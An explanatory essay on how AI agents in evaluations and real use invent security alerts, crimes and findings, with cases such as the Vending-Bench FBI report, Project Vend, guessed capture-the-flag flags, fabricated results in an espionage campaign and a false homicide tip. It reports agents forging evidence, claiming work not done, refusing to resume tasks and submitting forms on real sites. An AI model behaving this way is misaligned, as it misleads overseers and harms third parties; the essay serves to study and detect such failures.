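# Invented security alerts in AI agent evaluations: what they look like, why they occur and how they are detected

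## What counts as an invented security alert

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a command line, an email account or a web browser. A security alert is any statement by an agent that a breach, attack, crime or other compromise has happened or is happening. The alert is invented if its central event has no basis in anything the agent observed. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the best-known false crime report by an AI agent, in which an agent running a simulated vending-machine business reported a $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cyber financial crime.

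An alert can count as invented whatever the model's intent. A model may produce one because it has lost track of its task, or it may work out that an alert is false and file it anyway. The two alerts may use the same words, so a reader needs the record of the run and an understanding of how the test works to tell them apart, or to tell either from an honest mistake.

### How an agentic evaluation runs

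The simplest test of a language model is one question and one answer. An agentic evaluation has more parts, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names most of them. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt is a trial, and testers run several because a model's behavior varies between attempts. The evaluation harness is the software that supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tasks and records the steps.

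A trial begins when the harness sends the model its instructions and a description of the tools. The model replies with text and usually a tool call, which is a structured request such as "print this file". The surrounding software carries out the request, normally inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and returns the result to the model as a tool output. The model then uses the instructions, its own first step and the tool output to choose its next step. This loop repeats, for a few rounds or for thousands, until the agent submits a final report or reaches a limit on messages or time. A grader then scores the run. The grader can be code, another language model working from a rubric, or a person.

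Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, an agent can write a security alert in the transcript whether or not a break-in occurred in the environment.

A grader will catch a false alert only if its designers built it to look for one. For example, if the task is to keep a server online and the server stays online, the run passes, and an email in the record about a break-in that never happened may go unread.

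### What a log contains

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several other bodies, uses "log" for any record produced by running an AI system. An agent's log can include its instructions, the model's messages, tool calls, tool outputs, error codes and timestamps, and sometimes the scores. It may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, though whether testers have that text depends on the model and the setup.

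*Log Dataframes*, a documentation page for UK AISI's evaluation software Inspect, describes four levels of log data. The evaluation level covers the task, the model and the scores. Each evaluation contains samples, which have their own input, scores and errors. Each sample contains messages, which have a role and content. A separate table lists events with their type and timing.

A message's role matters when judging a false alert because it identifies where the text came from. Tool output comes from the environment, but terminal text inside one of the model's own messages comes from the model, even if it looks like tool output. The labels can mislead newcomers. In the excerpts that Backlund and Petersson print, the messages with the role "user" are automatic reminders to the model to carry on, not messages from a person.

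A complete log also holds more than the model can see at any one time. In most of the *Vending-Bench* runs, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, while a typical run used around 25 million. "Anything the agent observed" therefore has to mean anything it received during the run, even if it could no longer see it when it wrote the alert.

Even a complete log may not contain everything needed to establish what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not reveal whether somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The paper recommends that developers also keep details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Such records come close to ground truth, which is what happened in the test environment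 as recorded by a source that the agent could not alter. The source must be one the agent could not alter because an agent that writes a false line into a file and later reads the file back will receive its own invention as a genuine tool output.

### Five reports about one server

Suppose an agent guards a small company's server. Its instructions are to read the server's login record each morning, file a report, and email the engineer on call if there has been a break-in. It calls a tool that prints the record, and the output has four lines: three failed logins to the account of a known administrator, and then a successful login to the same account, two minutes later, from the address she uses every day. The ground truth is that she mistyped her password. (The login record is one file inside the test. The log is the record of the whole run, including the agent's reading of that file.)

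| Kind of report | What the login record contains | What the agent files |
|---|---|---|
| Correct report | The four lines | "Three failed logins, then a normal one from the administrator's usual address. Probably a mistyped password." |
| Scenario-true alert | The four lines, plus lines planted by the testers: a login from an unknown address at 03:12 and a copy of the customer database | "Someone logged in from an unknown address at 03:12 and copied the customer database." |
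| Misread alert | The four lines | "An attacker guessed the administrator's password on the fourth try and is inside the server." |
| Invented alert | The four lines | "Someone logged in from an unknown address at 03:12 and copied the customer database." |
| Invented alert after contrary reasoning | The four lines | The same sentence, after reasoning that runs: "Only the administrator's typos. Nothing happened. I will report a break-in." |

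The agent handles the evidence equally well in the correct report and the scenario-true alert, but the evidence itself differs. In the scenario-true alert, the testers typed those lines themselves, and no real company lost a database. The alert is still correct, because ground truth means what happened in the test environment. Testers plant wrongdoing to elicit such alerts, and it would be a mistake to count them as false alarms or as detections of real crimes.

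A misread alert is also false in the test environment, but it is based on lines that are really there. The suspicion is understandable, because three failures followed by a success could also be a lucky guess at a password. If the agent had written that the pattern deserved a check, the report would count as correct. Its mistake was to treat an attack as certain while giving too little weight to the familiar address. Ezell and colleagues would divide this further into errors of observation, where an agent fails to detect or attend to an input (here, by skipping over the address), and errors of understanding, where it fails to work out what the input means (here, by taking in the address and still concluding "attacker"). They define both as observable flaws in output or behaviour and don't assume that the agent has a human-like mental state.

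An alert is invented, rather than misread, when the agent observed nothing it could have interpreted as the alert's central event. "An attacker guessed the password on the fourth try" is a misreading, because it is an interpretation of the fourth line of the record. The claim that a database was copied at 03:12 is invented, because nothing in the record could be interpreted that way. An alert from an agent that never opened the record would also be invented, even if an intruder happened to be at work somewhere the agent never looked. Whether an alert is invented depends on what the agent had seen, not on whether the alert is true.

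The boundary between invented and misread alerts is not sharp. A report that an attacker guessed the password and then stole the database is invented if the theft is the central event, but misread, with an invented detail attached, if the central event is the break-in. Careful readers could disagree about which event is central. The vending-machine report, the most famous example, has the same problem. The fee was real and the agent's account was paying it, so the report is closer to a misread alert than one might expect.

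The last two rows of the table differ only in the agent's chain of thought. In the final row, it contains separate evidence that the model represented the alert as false. An invented alert with such evidence is a knowing fabrication. Without it, the label stays at "invented", even if a reader suspects the model knew. This evidence is weaker than a person's confession because, as Ezell and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced its actions.

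An alert's wording also isn't enough to classify it. The scenario-true alert and the invented alert in the table are the same sentence, and only a claim check, which compares the alert with the tool outputs and the ground truth, can distinguish them.

### Unsupported claims and forged evidence

Agents that file false alerts sometimes also misreport their own work. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) distinguish two kinds of misreporting among failures that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. They use "Deception" for an unsupported claim, in ordinary language, of having taken an action or investigated an issue. "Fabrication" requires forged evidence as well, such as a fake terminal log. In their example of Deception, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorized change to a configuration file when it had not. For Fabrication, they cite an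 agent that caused a crash and then shifted the blame by producing a false history of code changes. Both labels describe the output, and Al Hasan and Biswas say they do not infer the model's intent from them.

If an agent on the server adds "I checked the network traffic and it confirms the intrusion" but the log contains no such tool call, it has made an unsupported claim. If it adds a made-up terminal listing with a login at 03:12, it has forged evidence. Either addition could accompany a misread alert as easily as an invented one, because the labels concern the support an agent offers for its account, not whether the central event has any basis. An invented alert with no claim of investigation and no fake listing would arguably fit neither label, since it describes an outside event rather than the agent's own work.

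Of the 547 confirmed failures in their sample, Al Hasan and Biswas label 86 (15.7%) as Deception and 53 (9.7%) as Fabrication. They began with 16,586 reports from 13 code repositories, used a vote among three language models to cut these to 789, and then reviewed those by hand. One incident can carry several labels, so the two counts may overlap and can't simply be added. They also code what agents did after each type of request, and find 60 cases of fabrication in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the entire taxonomy. The two sets of figures evidently follow different coding, so they can't be combined.

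The percentages are shares of the complaints people filed. People file a report when they notice that something has gone wrong, so the data leave out sessions that went well. Al Hasan and Biswas say that their data cannot yield a probability of failure per task. The study is therefore good evidence that agents forge terminal output in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often they do it.

### Measurements nearby and four explanations

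Nobody appears to have published a rate for invented security alerts as a class. The available evidence consists of individual cases, some of them well documented, and measurements of related behaviour.

*LEGION* (2026) is among the closest of those measurements. In this benchmark, agents investigate simulated attacks and report what they find. Each scenario comes with a list of the internet addresses, domains and email addresses that belong to the attack. The benchmark scores what share of the list appears in the agent's report, and what share of the items the agent names are on the list. A low second score means that the agent named items that weren't part of the attack. It doesn't show whether the agent misjudged items it had seen or made them up, because the scoring only checks the text against the list. Every scenario also includes attack events, whereas measuring the rate of invented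 alerts would require runs in which nothing had happened, like the morning on the server.

The recorded cases have four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same run. An agent may lose track of its situation over a long run, mistake an ordinary event for a disaster and build on that error. It may invent a finding because the task demands one and there is nothing to find. Similarly, in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model guessed at the hidden strings that prove a security puzzle has been solved and claimed progress without evidence. A false alert may also serve a purpose, such as excusing a failure or ending a task that the agent would otherwise have to finish. Finally, the test itself may cause the false alarm, because its designers planted wrongdoing or built an environment so odd that suspicion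 was reasonable.

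## The view that agents lose track of their situation

On the view that agents lose track of their situation, a false alert begins with an ordinary mistake early in a long run. The agent treats the mistake as fact and interprets later events to fit it, until something harmless happens that seems to make sense only as an attack or a theft. This explanation doesn't require the model to gain anything from the alert or to represent it as false.

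Researchers use the term "long-term coherence" for the ability that fails in such runs. *MerchantBench*, a 2026 benchmark in which agents manage an online shop, defines it as the capacity to keep acting purposefully over long periods while adapting decisions to accumulated evidence. Adapting to evidence is the important part for false alerts, because an agent can hold to a single account of events for hundreds of messages and be wrong throughout.

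### How the vending-machine test works

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the AI safety company Andon Labs, built Vending-Bench to test coherence separately from difficulty, so each part of the job of running a simulated vending machine is easy. The agent looks up suppliers on the web, emails an order, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. The language model GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how much the customers buy. The agent instructs a sub-agent to do physical work, such as filling the machine and emptying the cash box. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

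Because the model's memory held only 30,000 tokens, Backlund and Petersson gave it three places to keep notes: a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model behind the FBI report, wrote long daily summaries to the scratchpad and never read them back.

A run lasts 2,000 messages, unless the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Nine models each had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task worked at it for five hours through a chat window and finished with a net worth of $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, the highest of any model, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. Every model's worst run fell short of the person's result, though the comparison is uneven because the person had only one attempt and each model had five chances to do badly. The model that wrote the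 FBI report was therefore the strongest in the test and could do the job well.

### From a late delivery to a cyber crime

The run in which the agent tried to contact the FBI was the shortest of Sonnet's five, at about 18 simulated days. A supplier had emailed to confirm an order and give an expected arrival date. On that date, the agent assumed that the goods were in storage and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the agent starts work in the morning, and deliveries can arrive later in the day. The sub-agent found nothing to stock and returned an error. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery notice or checking the storage again later.

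The agent looked for a system failure instead. It also thought the business would end after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. By message 190 of 1,076, it was searching the web for emergency contacts. Three messages later it wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

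The simulation had no way to close a business, as Petersson said in a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast. The closing notice changed only the agent's own record of events, and the simulator kept deducting $2 a day.

The agent noticed the next deduction, and at message 311 it falsely reported the charge as unauthorized. The deduction was real, and it would have been improper if the business had closed. But the business had not closed. The agent itself had introduced that false premise 66 messages earlier.

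The email to the FBI, at message 359, also described an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", with unauthorized access and a compromised vending-machine system. A fee that arrives on schedule is no evidence of a break-in, so the agent invented that part.

The simulation was not programmed to send replies from the FBI. The agent kept receiving automatic reminders to continue, and at message 391 it refused, saying that the business was dead and only crimes were occurring. Twenty messages later it produced what looks like an entry in a federal crime database, with a case status, a statute, and figures of $24 stolen and $476 still under attack. No tool returned that text, but the two sums add up to the opening balance of $500, so the agent appears to have counted every fee since the first day as stolen, including those it paid while it still treated the business as open. The agent had given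 up with 95% of its starting money left, and the $476 is also the final net worth of Sonnet's worst run.

By message 430 it was citing the laws of physics as proof that the business did not exist. It never went back to work.

The order of events favours a breakdown over a motive as the explanation for the false alert. The agent closed the business more than a hundred messages before it wrote to the FBI, so it did not need a crime as a reason to stop. But it later cited the crime as a reason not to resume, which leaves some room for the view that a false alert serves a purpose.

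### The same mistake in other models

Several other models made the same mistake about deliveries but behaved quite differently afterwards. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini assumed that goods in transit had arrived, then looked for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and it continued to do so for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left.

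Claude 3.5 Haiku made the accusation most similar to Sonnet's. It checked the storage once, before its order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken payment and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day. Its first notices gave him 30 days before legal action. It kept shortening the deadline and, long after the products had arrived, gave him one second to pay $30,926.50.

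These endings have little in common apart from the mistake that started them. Even if Sonnet's report served some aim, one would still have to explain why a similar error left another model typing commands that nothing received. The coherence view explains all of these runs with one cause, assuming only that models differ in how they write after they have gone wrong.

In one run, an agent recovered after rereading an email it had already seen. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure by message 245. At message 1,081, it reread the delivery notice and found that the email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the goods loaded and made some sales.

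### Whether a full memory causes the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot be the sole cause of the breakdowns. If it were to blame, agents should fail while their 30,000-token memory is filling. For each model, they compared the average day on which the memory first filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled on day 51, and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku's memory filled on day 32, but its sales had already stopped on day 8. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their abstract, Backlund and Petersson go further and suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits at all.

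That correlation depends too heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to support the stronger claim. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Without that model, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.81. Its average and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that its entry comes from one run instead of five. But a high correlation would not prove that a full memory causes breakdowns, because an agent that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its memory and to fail.

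The comparison also doesn't account for forgetting. Once the memory is full, every new message pushes an old one out, so an agent that fails because it has forgotten something should fail after that point. Seven of the nine models failed after it. The table gives averages, so it doesn't show whether the memory was full when Sonnet wrote to the FBI. A separate experiment with GPT-4o mini is better evidence against forgetting, because agents with larger memories did worse than agents with smaller ones, though there were only five runs per setting.

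Backlund seems to remember the result differently. He told Latent Space that the main lesson was that very full context windows crashed the models, which is hard to reconcile with the test in his own paper. One of the interviewers made a more interesting suggestion, that the cause was repetition, since the agent kept trying to quit and kept seeing the charge, perhaps thirty times.

Some evidence for an effect of repetition comes from the real vending machines that Andon Labs later installed in company offices. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that many models tend towards grandiose language, which seems to grow as agents read their own output and one another's. In one deployment, customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs staff handled by hand. The agent acting as chief executive, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly observed that the staff had not replied for more than 30 minutes.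 But it wrote page after page about a nuclear payment apocalypse and the annihilation of its empire, and created many useless notes and tasks in the same style.

It named no attacker and reported no crime, so this was not a security alert. But it shows how an agent can escalate a true, trivial observation into a claimed catastrophe when its own text makes up much of what it reads next. The same process could explain how Sonnet went from reporting an unauthorized charge to describing a federal crime scene. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by removing the agent's own alarmed messages from its history and letting it continue.

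### The shopkeeper that invented a meeting

The other well-known case involved real people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the full history would not fit into its context.

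On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

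Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius responded with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Probably nobody received them, because the email tool could not send real emails. Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe that it was a person. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to work.

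The episode is an uncertain example of an invented security alert because Anthropic does not quote the agent's emails to security, in which it may have claimed a breach or merely asked for help. The note about the meeting is a better example. In it, the agent claimed that someone had tampered with it, but nothing it had observed supported that. Unlike with the vending-machine fee, there was no real event for the agent to misread.

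The first inventions, Sarah and the contract signing, fit the coherence view because they only caused the agent trouble. The invented meeting fits less well because it gave the agent a convenient way out. Anthropic says the episode illustrates how unpredictable these models are over long contexts, but also says it does not know what triggered the episode. Parts of the setup were also deceptive. For instance, the agent had discovered that the channel described to it as email was really Slack.

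### Later models and longer runs

If lost coherence causes false crime reports, more coherent models should file fewer of them. Results from Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the original test, suggest that models have become more coherent. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model operates its machine for a full simulated year, and the result is averaged over five runs. The new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, as TechFeed reports, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 turned its $500 into an average of $11,181.87. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so the models are still far from good at business. But while Sonnet's sales in the original test stopped after 102 days on average, Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that models now "survive the full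 year all the time".

False crime reports seem to have faded along with the breakdowns. One of the Latent Space interviewers remarked that later models no longer appear to have these problems, and Backlund agreed. The competitive version of the test provides an address for reports to management, and every message to it receives the same automatic reply, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Agents therefore had an easy way to report wrongdoing, but the misconduct that TechRepublic describes from those runs includes no invented crime.

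This is the impression of people who know the runs well, but it isn't a count. Petersson told Latent Space that the team would ask a language model to look through the records for anything interesting. Such a search would probably have found a report to the FBI but might have missed a milder false accusation. Andon Labs also changed the test between versions, so better models are not the only possible reason for the difference. Some of the new suppliers are dishonest, so an agent that accuses one of cheating may be right.

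Lapses still occur. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs had to tell it to look the policy up. In a 2026 conference talk, Petersson described a GPT-5.5 agent that ran a café and defended its opening hours by saying there had been no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at those times.

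The café agent's reasoning has the same form as Sonnet's. It started from a true observation, the absence of sales, and ignored its own part in causing it. But it drew a mundane conclusion and carried on working. Luna overlooked a real problem, which is the opposite of a false alarm. Losing track of the situation evidently leads to a crime report only if something else pushes the agent towards alarm. The coherence view explains little about what that is, beyond the tendency of some models to escalate their own language.

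### Why better coherence has not ended invention

Lost coherence does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a model can stay coherent through a long task and still assert events that never happened. Improved coherence since 2025 may have nearly ended invented reports of crime in the vending tests, but models have continued to invent other things. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5, which had a record score on a year-long task, made up competing offers when it negotiated with suppliers. This was deceptive business conduct, not a security alert.

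An agent can also invent facts in response to a question, without a long chain of errors, a crisis to misinterpret or mounting alarm. One of the agents in Andon Labs' report, running on the open model gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a dedicated team set its prices. When the customer asked for the team members' names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had none to give, then supplied four.

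A defender of the coherence view can reply that these are different behaviours, and that the view was only meant to cover alerts that follow a breakdown. This seems right, and it makes the view easier to check. In a run that has broken down, the false premise should appear in the log before the alert, as the closing notice did in Sonnet's run, and the agent should then treat that premise as fact. Long runs, where small errors can accumulate, should produce more such alerts than short ones. But an alert a few steps into a short task, from an agent that has just read its evidence correctly, needs another explanation.

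## The view that tasks which demand a finding get an invented one

Most security tasks ask for a particular kind of answer, such as a flaw in a program or the address an intruder came from. If the evidence contains no such thing, the agent can return an empty answer or invent a finding. On this view, the task encourages agents to invent one because a finding is rewarded more than an empty answer. This could explain false reports early in a short run, which lost coherence does not explain.

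### How a task can reward invention

Suppose the engineer in the earlier server example changes the agent's instructions from sending an email if there has been a break-in to describing "this morning's break-in". The login record still holds only the four lines about a mistyped password. The reporting software rejects any report with a blank description, and the agent has no accepted way to answer that nothing happened. The grader, a second language model, reads only the finished report, not the login record. A well-organised but invented account of a theft at 03:12 will therefore score as well as a true one, and better than an honest refusal.

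A little arithmetic captures the incentive. Let the grader give 1 point for a finding it accepts and h points for an honest "nothing found", and let it deduct c points for a finding it rejects. If an invented finding gets past the grader with probability q, its expected score is q − (1 − q)c, and invention pays whenever

q − (1 − q)c > h.

If the honest answer and a rejected finding both earn zero, inventing a finding scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being accepted. If the honest answer earns half a point and a rejected finding loses one point, an invented finding must be accepted more than three times in four to score better on average. A grader that checks the evidence lowers the chance of acceptance (q), and one that gives credit for "nothing found" raises the score for the honest answer (h).

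But a model under test gains nothing from its score, which is recorded after the run ends and doesn't change the model. The incentive must therefore come from somewhere else. One source is the instructions, since a request to describe the break-in implies that there was one and that a good answer describes it. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. If the graders often accepted unsupported findings, training would have strengthened a habit of supplying them, and the habit could persist in a test that doesn't reward it.

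If the task instructions cause agents to invent alerts, adding a sentence that permits "nothing found" as an answer should prevent most of the inventions. Agents that learned the habit in training should still invent at least some alerts after that sentence is added.

### Guessed flags in a joint government exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives some figures for what agents do when they cannot find what a security task asks for. It covers tests by a network of AI safety institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, together with the European Commission. UK AISI led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australian testers and the EU AI Office.

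The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent has to find and submit a hidden string, the flag. Forty puzzles came from Cybench, a professional-level set, and 79 from Intercode, which proved much easier. Two openly released models, which the testers call Model E and Model F, had ten attempts at each puzzle, with a command line, Python and up to 2.5 million tokens. Model E solved about two thirds of its Intercode attempts, and Model F solved somewhat more than half. Both models failed about nine in ten of their Cybench attempts.

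Seah and colleagues counted any factually incorrect, misleading or unjustified information from an agent as a hallucination. They found hallucinations in 75.7% of Model F's runs and 66.4% of Model E's. The difference by outcome was much larger, with hallucinations in 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones. At first sight this fits the demand view, since the agent in a failed run didn't find what the task asked for.

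The definition produces part of that difference. An agent that submits a wrong flag has given incorrect information, so the same act fails the task and counts as a hallucination. The definition also covers ordinary mistakes that involve no invention. One of the examples is a plan to decode a flag with the wrong method. A narrower measure exists for the Intercode runs at standard settings. A language model scanned the logs for invented solutions and found them in what Seah and colleagues call a large minority. They warn that such scans miss some cases and report false ones.

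The percentages also seem to be averages over groups of unequal size. The groups average about 71% whether Seah and colleagues divide the runs by model, puzzle set, prompt or outcome, which would be a strange coincidence if each figure were a share of all runs. Since nearly all failed runs contained a hallucination and most Cybench runs failed, the true share for Cybench is probably well above the reported 70%.

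The examples are more useful than the rates. Model F submitted one flag "as a long shot" and another that was just "this_is_the_flag" in the required format. A guess that the agent calls a long shot isn't a false report, although Seah and colleagues list it as a hallucination. "Okay, now we have the source code!" is closer to one, because they present it as a claim of progress without evidence. Model E's inventions were more polished. It described hidden text in the output of an image-analysis program that, as the log later showed, wasn't installed. It also reported the wrong result for a calculation.

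The guesses make sense given the arithmetic above. The testers marked each run correct or incorrect, so an agent that gave up scored no better than one that guessed wrongly, and a lucky guess would have counted. The invented output of a missing program is harder to explain this way, because the testers scored only the flag and a made-up result doesn't contain it. If a reward led to such inventions, it probably came from training.

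The exercise also doesn't reproduce the full mechanism, because both models could end an attempt with a tool called give_up. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs and Model E fewer than 10%, yet Model F had the higher hallucination rate. One would expect the opposite if an exit were enough to prevent invention, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The exit also didn't always work. In one run the agent announced that it was giving up, wrote out the request, and then repeated the announcement on the next turn.

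Faults in the test environment made some puzzles harder than their designers intended. In one Intercode task, the agents had to download a file, but their virtual machine (the simulated computer they worked on) could not find the website, although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. All twenty attempts failed. In another task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues say that the affected tasks could still be solved by other means, but that the faults may have lowered the success rates.

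A missing file is a good reason to report that the task cannot go ahead as written, and the demand view predicts more invention in runs with these faults. The published hallucination rates don't separate runs with faults from runs without them, so readers can't test this prediction from the report.

Run length could instead explain the high rate in failed runs, which averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones. In a longer run, an agent has more opportunities to write something false and, on the coherence view, more time to lose track of its situation. Comparing only the first 28 messages of each run would be fairer, though harder puzzles would still be overrepresented among the failures.

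### False findings in an espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that provides evidence from real use rather than from a test. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to the company's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

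Anthropic reports that "Claude frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data during autonomous operations". Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic calls this hallucination and says the attackers had to validate every result Claude claimed.

The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. As far as its instructions showed, the agent was doing an ordinary security job, in which clients pay for findings. Its supervisors also relied heavily on its reports. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the agent worked alone for one to four hours. An operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step, which meant mostly judging the agent's summary of its work.

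Some of the inventions would have been discovered quickly, however, because anyone who tried the reported login would see that it didn't work. The agent could have checked this before making the claim, since its job included testing which login details gave access to what. An agent trying to satisfy the operators should have avoided false claims that they would discover within minutes. A habit of reporting success fits these cases better than a calculation about what the operators would believe.

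The account gives no counts, no examples from the logs and no description of what the agent had seen before it made a false claim. Anthropic's wording implies that fabrication was rarer than exaggeration, and calling public information a critical discovery is exaggeration. The agent was on the attacking side and its false claims were claims of success, so none of them was a security alert.

Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret the false findings, since it describes them as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But it is also admitting that its product reported things that weren't true, which makes the basic claim easier to believe. The public scepticism covered in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* was about a different claim by Anthropic, that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign.

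### Real behaviour under invented preconditions

An agent can produce a worthless finding without saying anything false about the software. In May 2026 a software maintainer who posts as defnull described this pattern in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. The reports he received started with something a program really does, added the assumption that an attacker had already broken in or that somebody had ignored basic security practice, and presented the consequence as a vulnerability in the program.

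One report concerned signed cookies, which are small pieces of data that a web application stores in each visitor's browser and signs with a secret key so it can detect changes. According to the report, if the key leaked, an attacker could use a forged cookie to run code on the server. That may be true, but a leaked key is already a serious breach, and the report included no reason to think that the program would leak it.

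Another report identified an internal function that fails when it receives malformed text, and described this as a way to take the service down. The demonstration called the function directly, bypassing its usual safeguards, and the report did not show how an outsider could trigger the failure.

On the quiet morning in the server example, an agent required to list security findings might write, "An attacker with the administrator's password could copy the customer database." This sentence doesn't assert that anything happened, so a claim check would find nothing false in it, and it doesn't meet the definition of an invented alert. But it would still fill the required field, and a grader with no access to the server could easily mistake it for a discovery.

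The maintainer's explanation is a blunt version of the demand view. In his experience, the pattern is most common when somebody explicitly asks an AI to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. "It would rather hallucinate a finding than admit that it found nothing", he writes. The condition he describes is the one that matters here, although reports alone cannot show whether a model prefers anything.

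His sample is also skewed, because he sees only the reports that people choose to send him. People usually have no reason to write to the maintainer when an AI audit finds nothing. He could regularly receive reports with invented preconditions even if most audits of sound software ended with a truthful report of no findings.

He advises people who read such reports to ask for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, and to reassess the severity without counting any breach assumed in the report. He makes an exception for a real bug that greatly increases the damage from another common bug. Such a bug deserves a fix, though usually not the confidential handling that maintainers reserve for security issues. In the arithmetic above, these demands lower q, since it is rarely possible to show how an invented precondition would come about.

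### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

During an automated test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip was a false incident report, not a security alert. The killing was real and the police had publicized it, so the agent invented only the witness account. Still, few recorded cases are clearer examples of an agent making up information to fill in a form.

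Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report sorts the behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic considers all of the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year, and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

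The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic describing the agent's assignment as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

One of the random pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The agent wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area around" a street named on the page. But the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The agent also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the optional name and contact fields blank.

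According to the department's records, the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it for investigation. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic's representatives met police officials the next day. The department called the delay unacceptable.

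The agent may have been only filling in a form, though how much that excuses is open to question. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic read the transcript and concluded that Claude seemed to be creating example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company says its view may change with further analysis. The details support this reading. The text resembles what people write in such forms, but it refers to a description that didn't exist and asks for a reply without giving an address. Someone trying to mislead detectives would be unlikely to do either.

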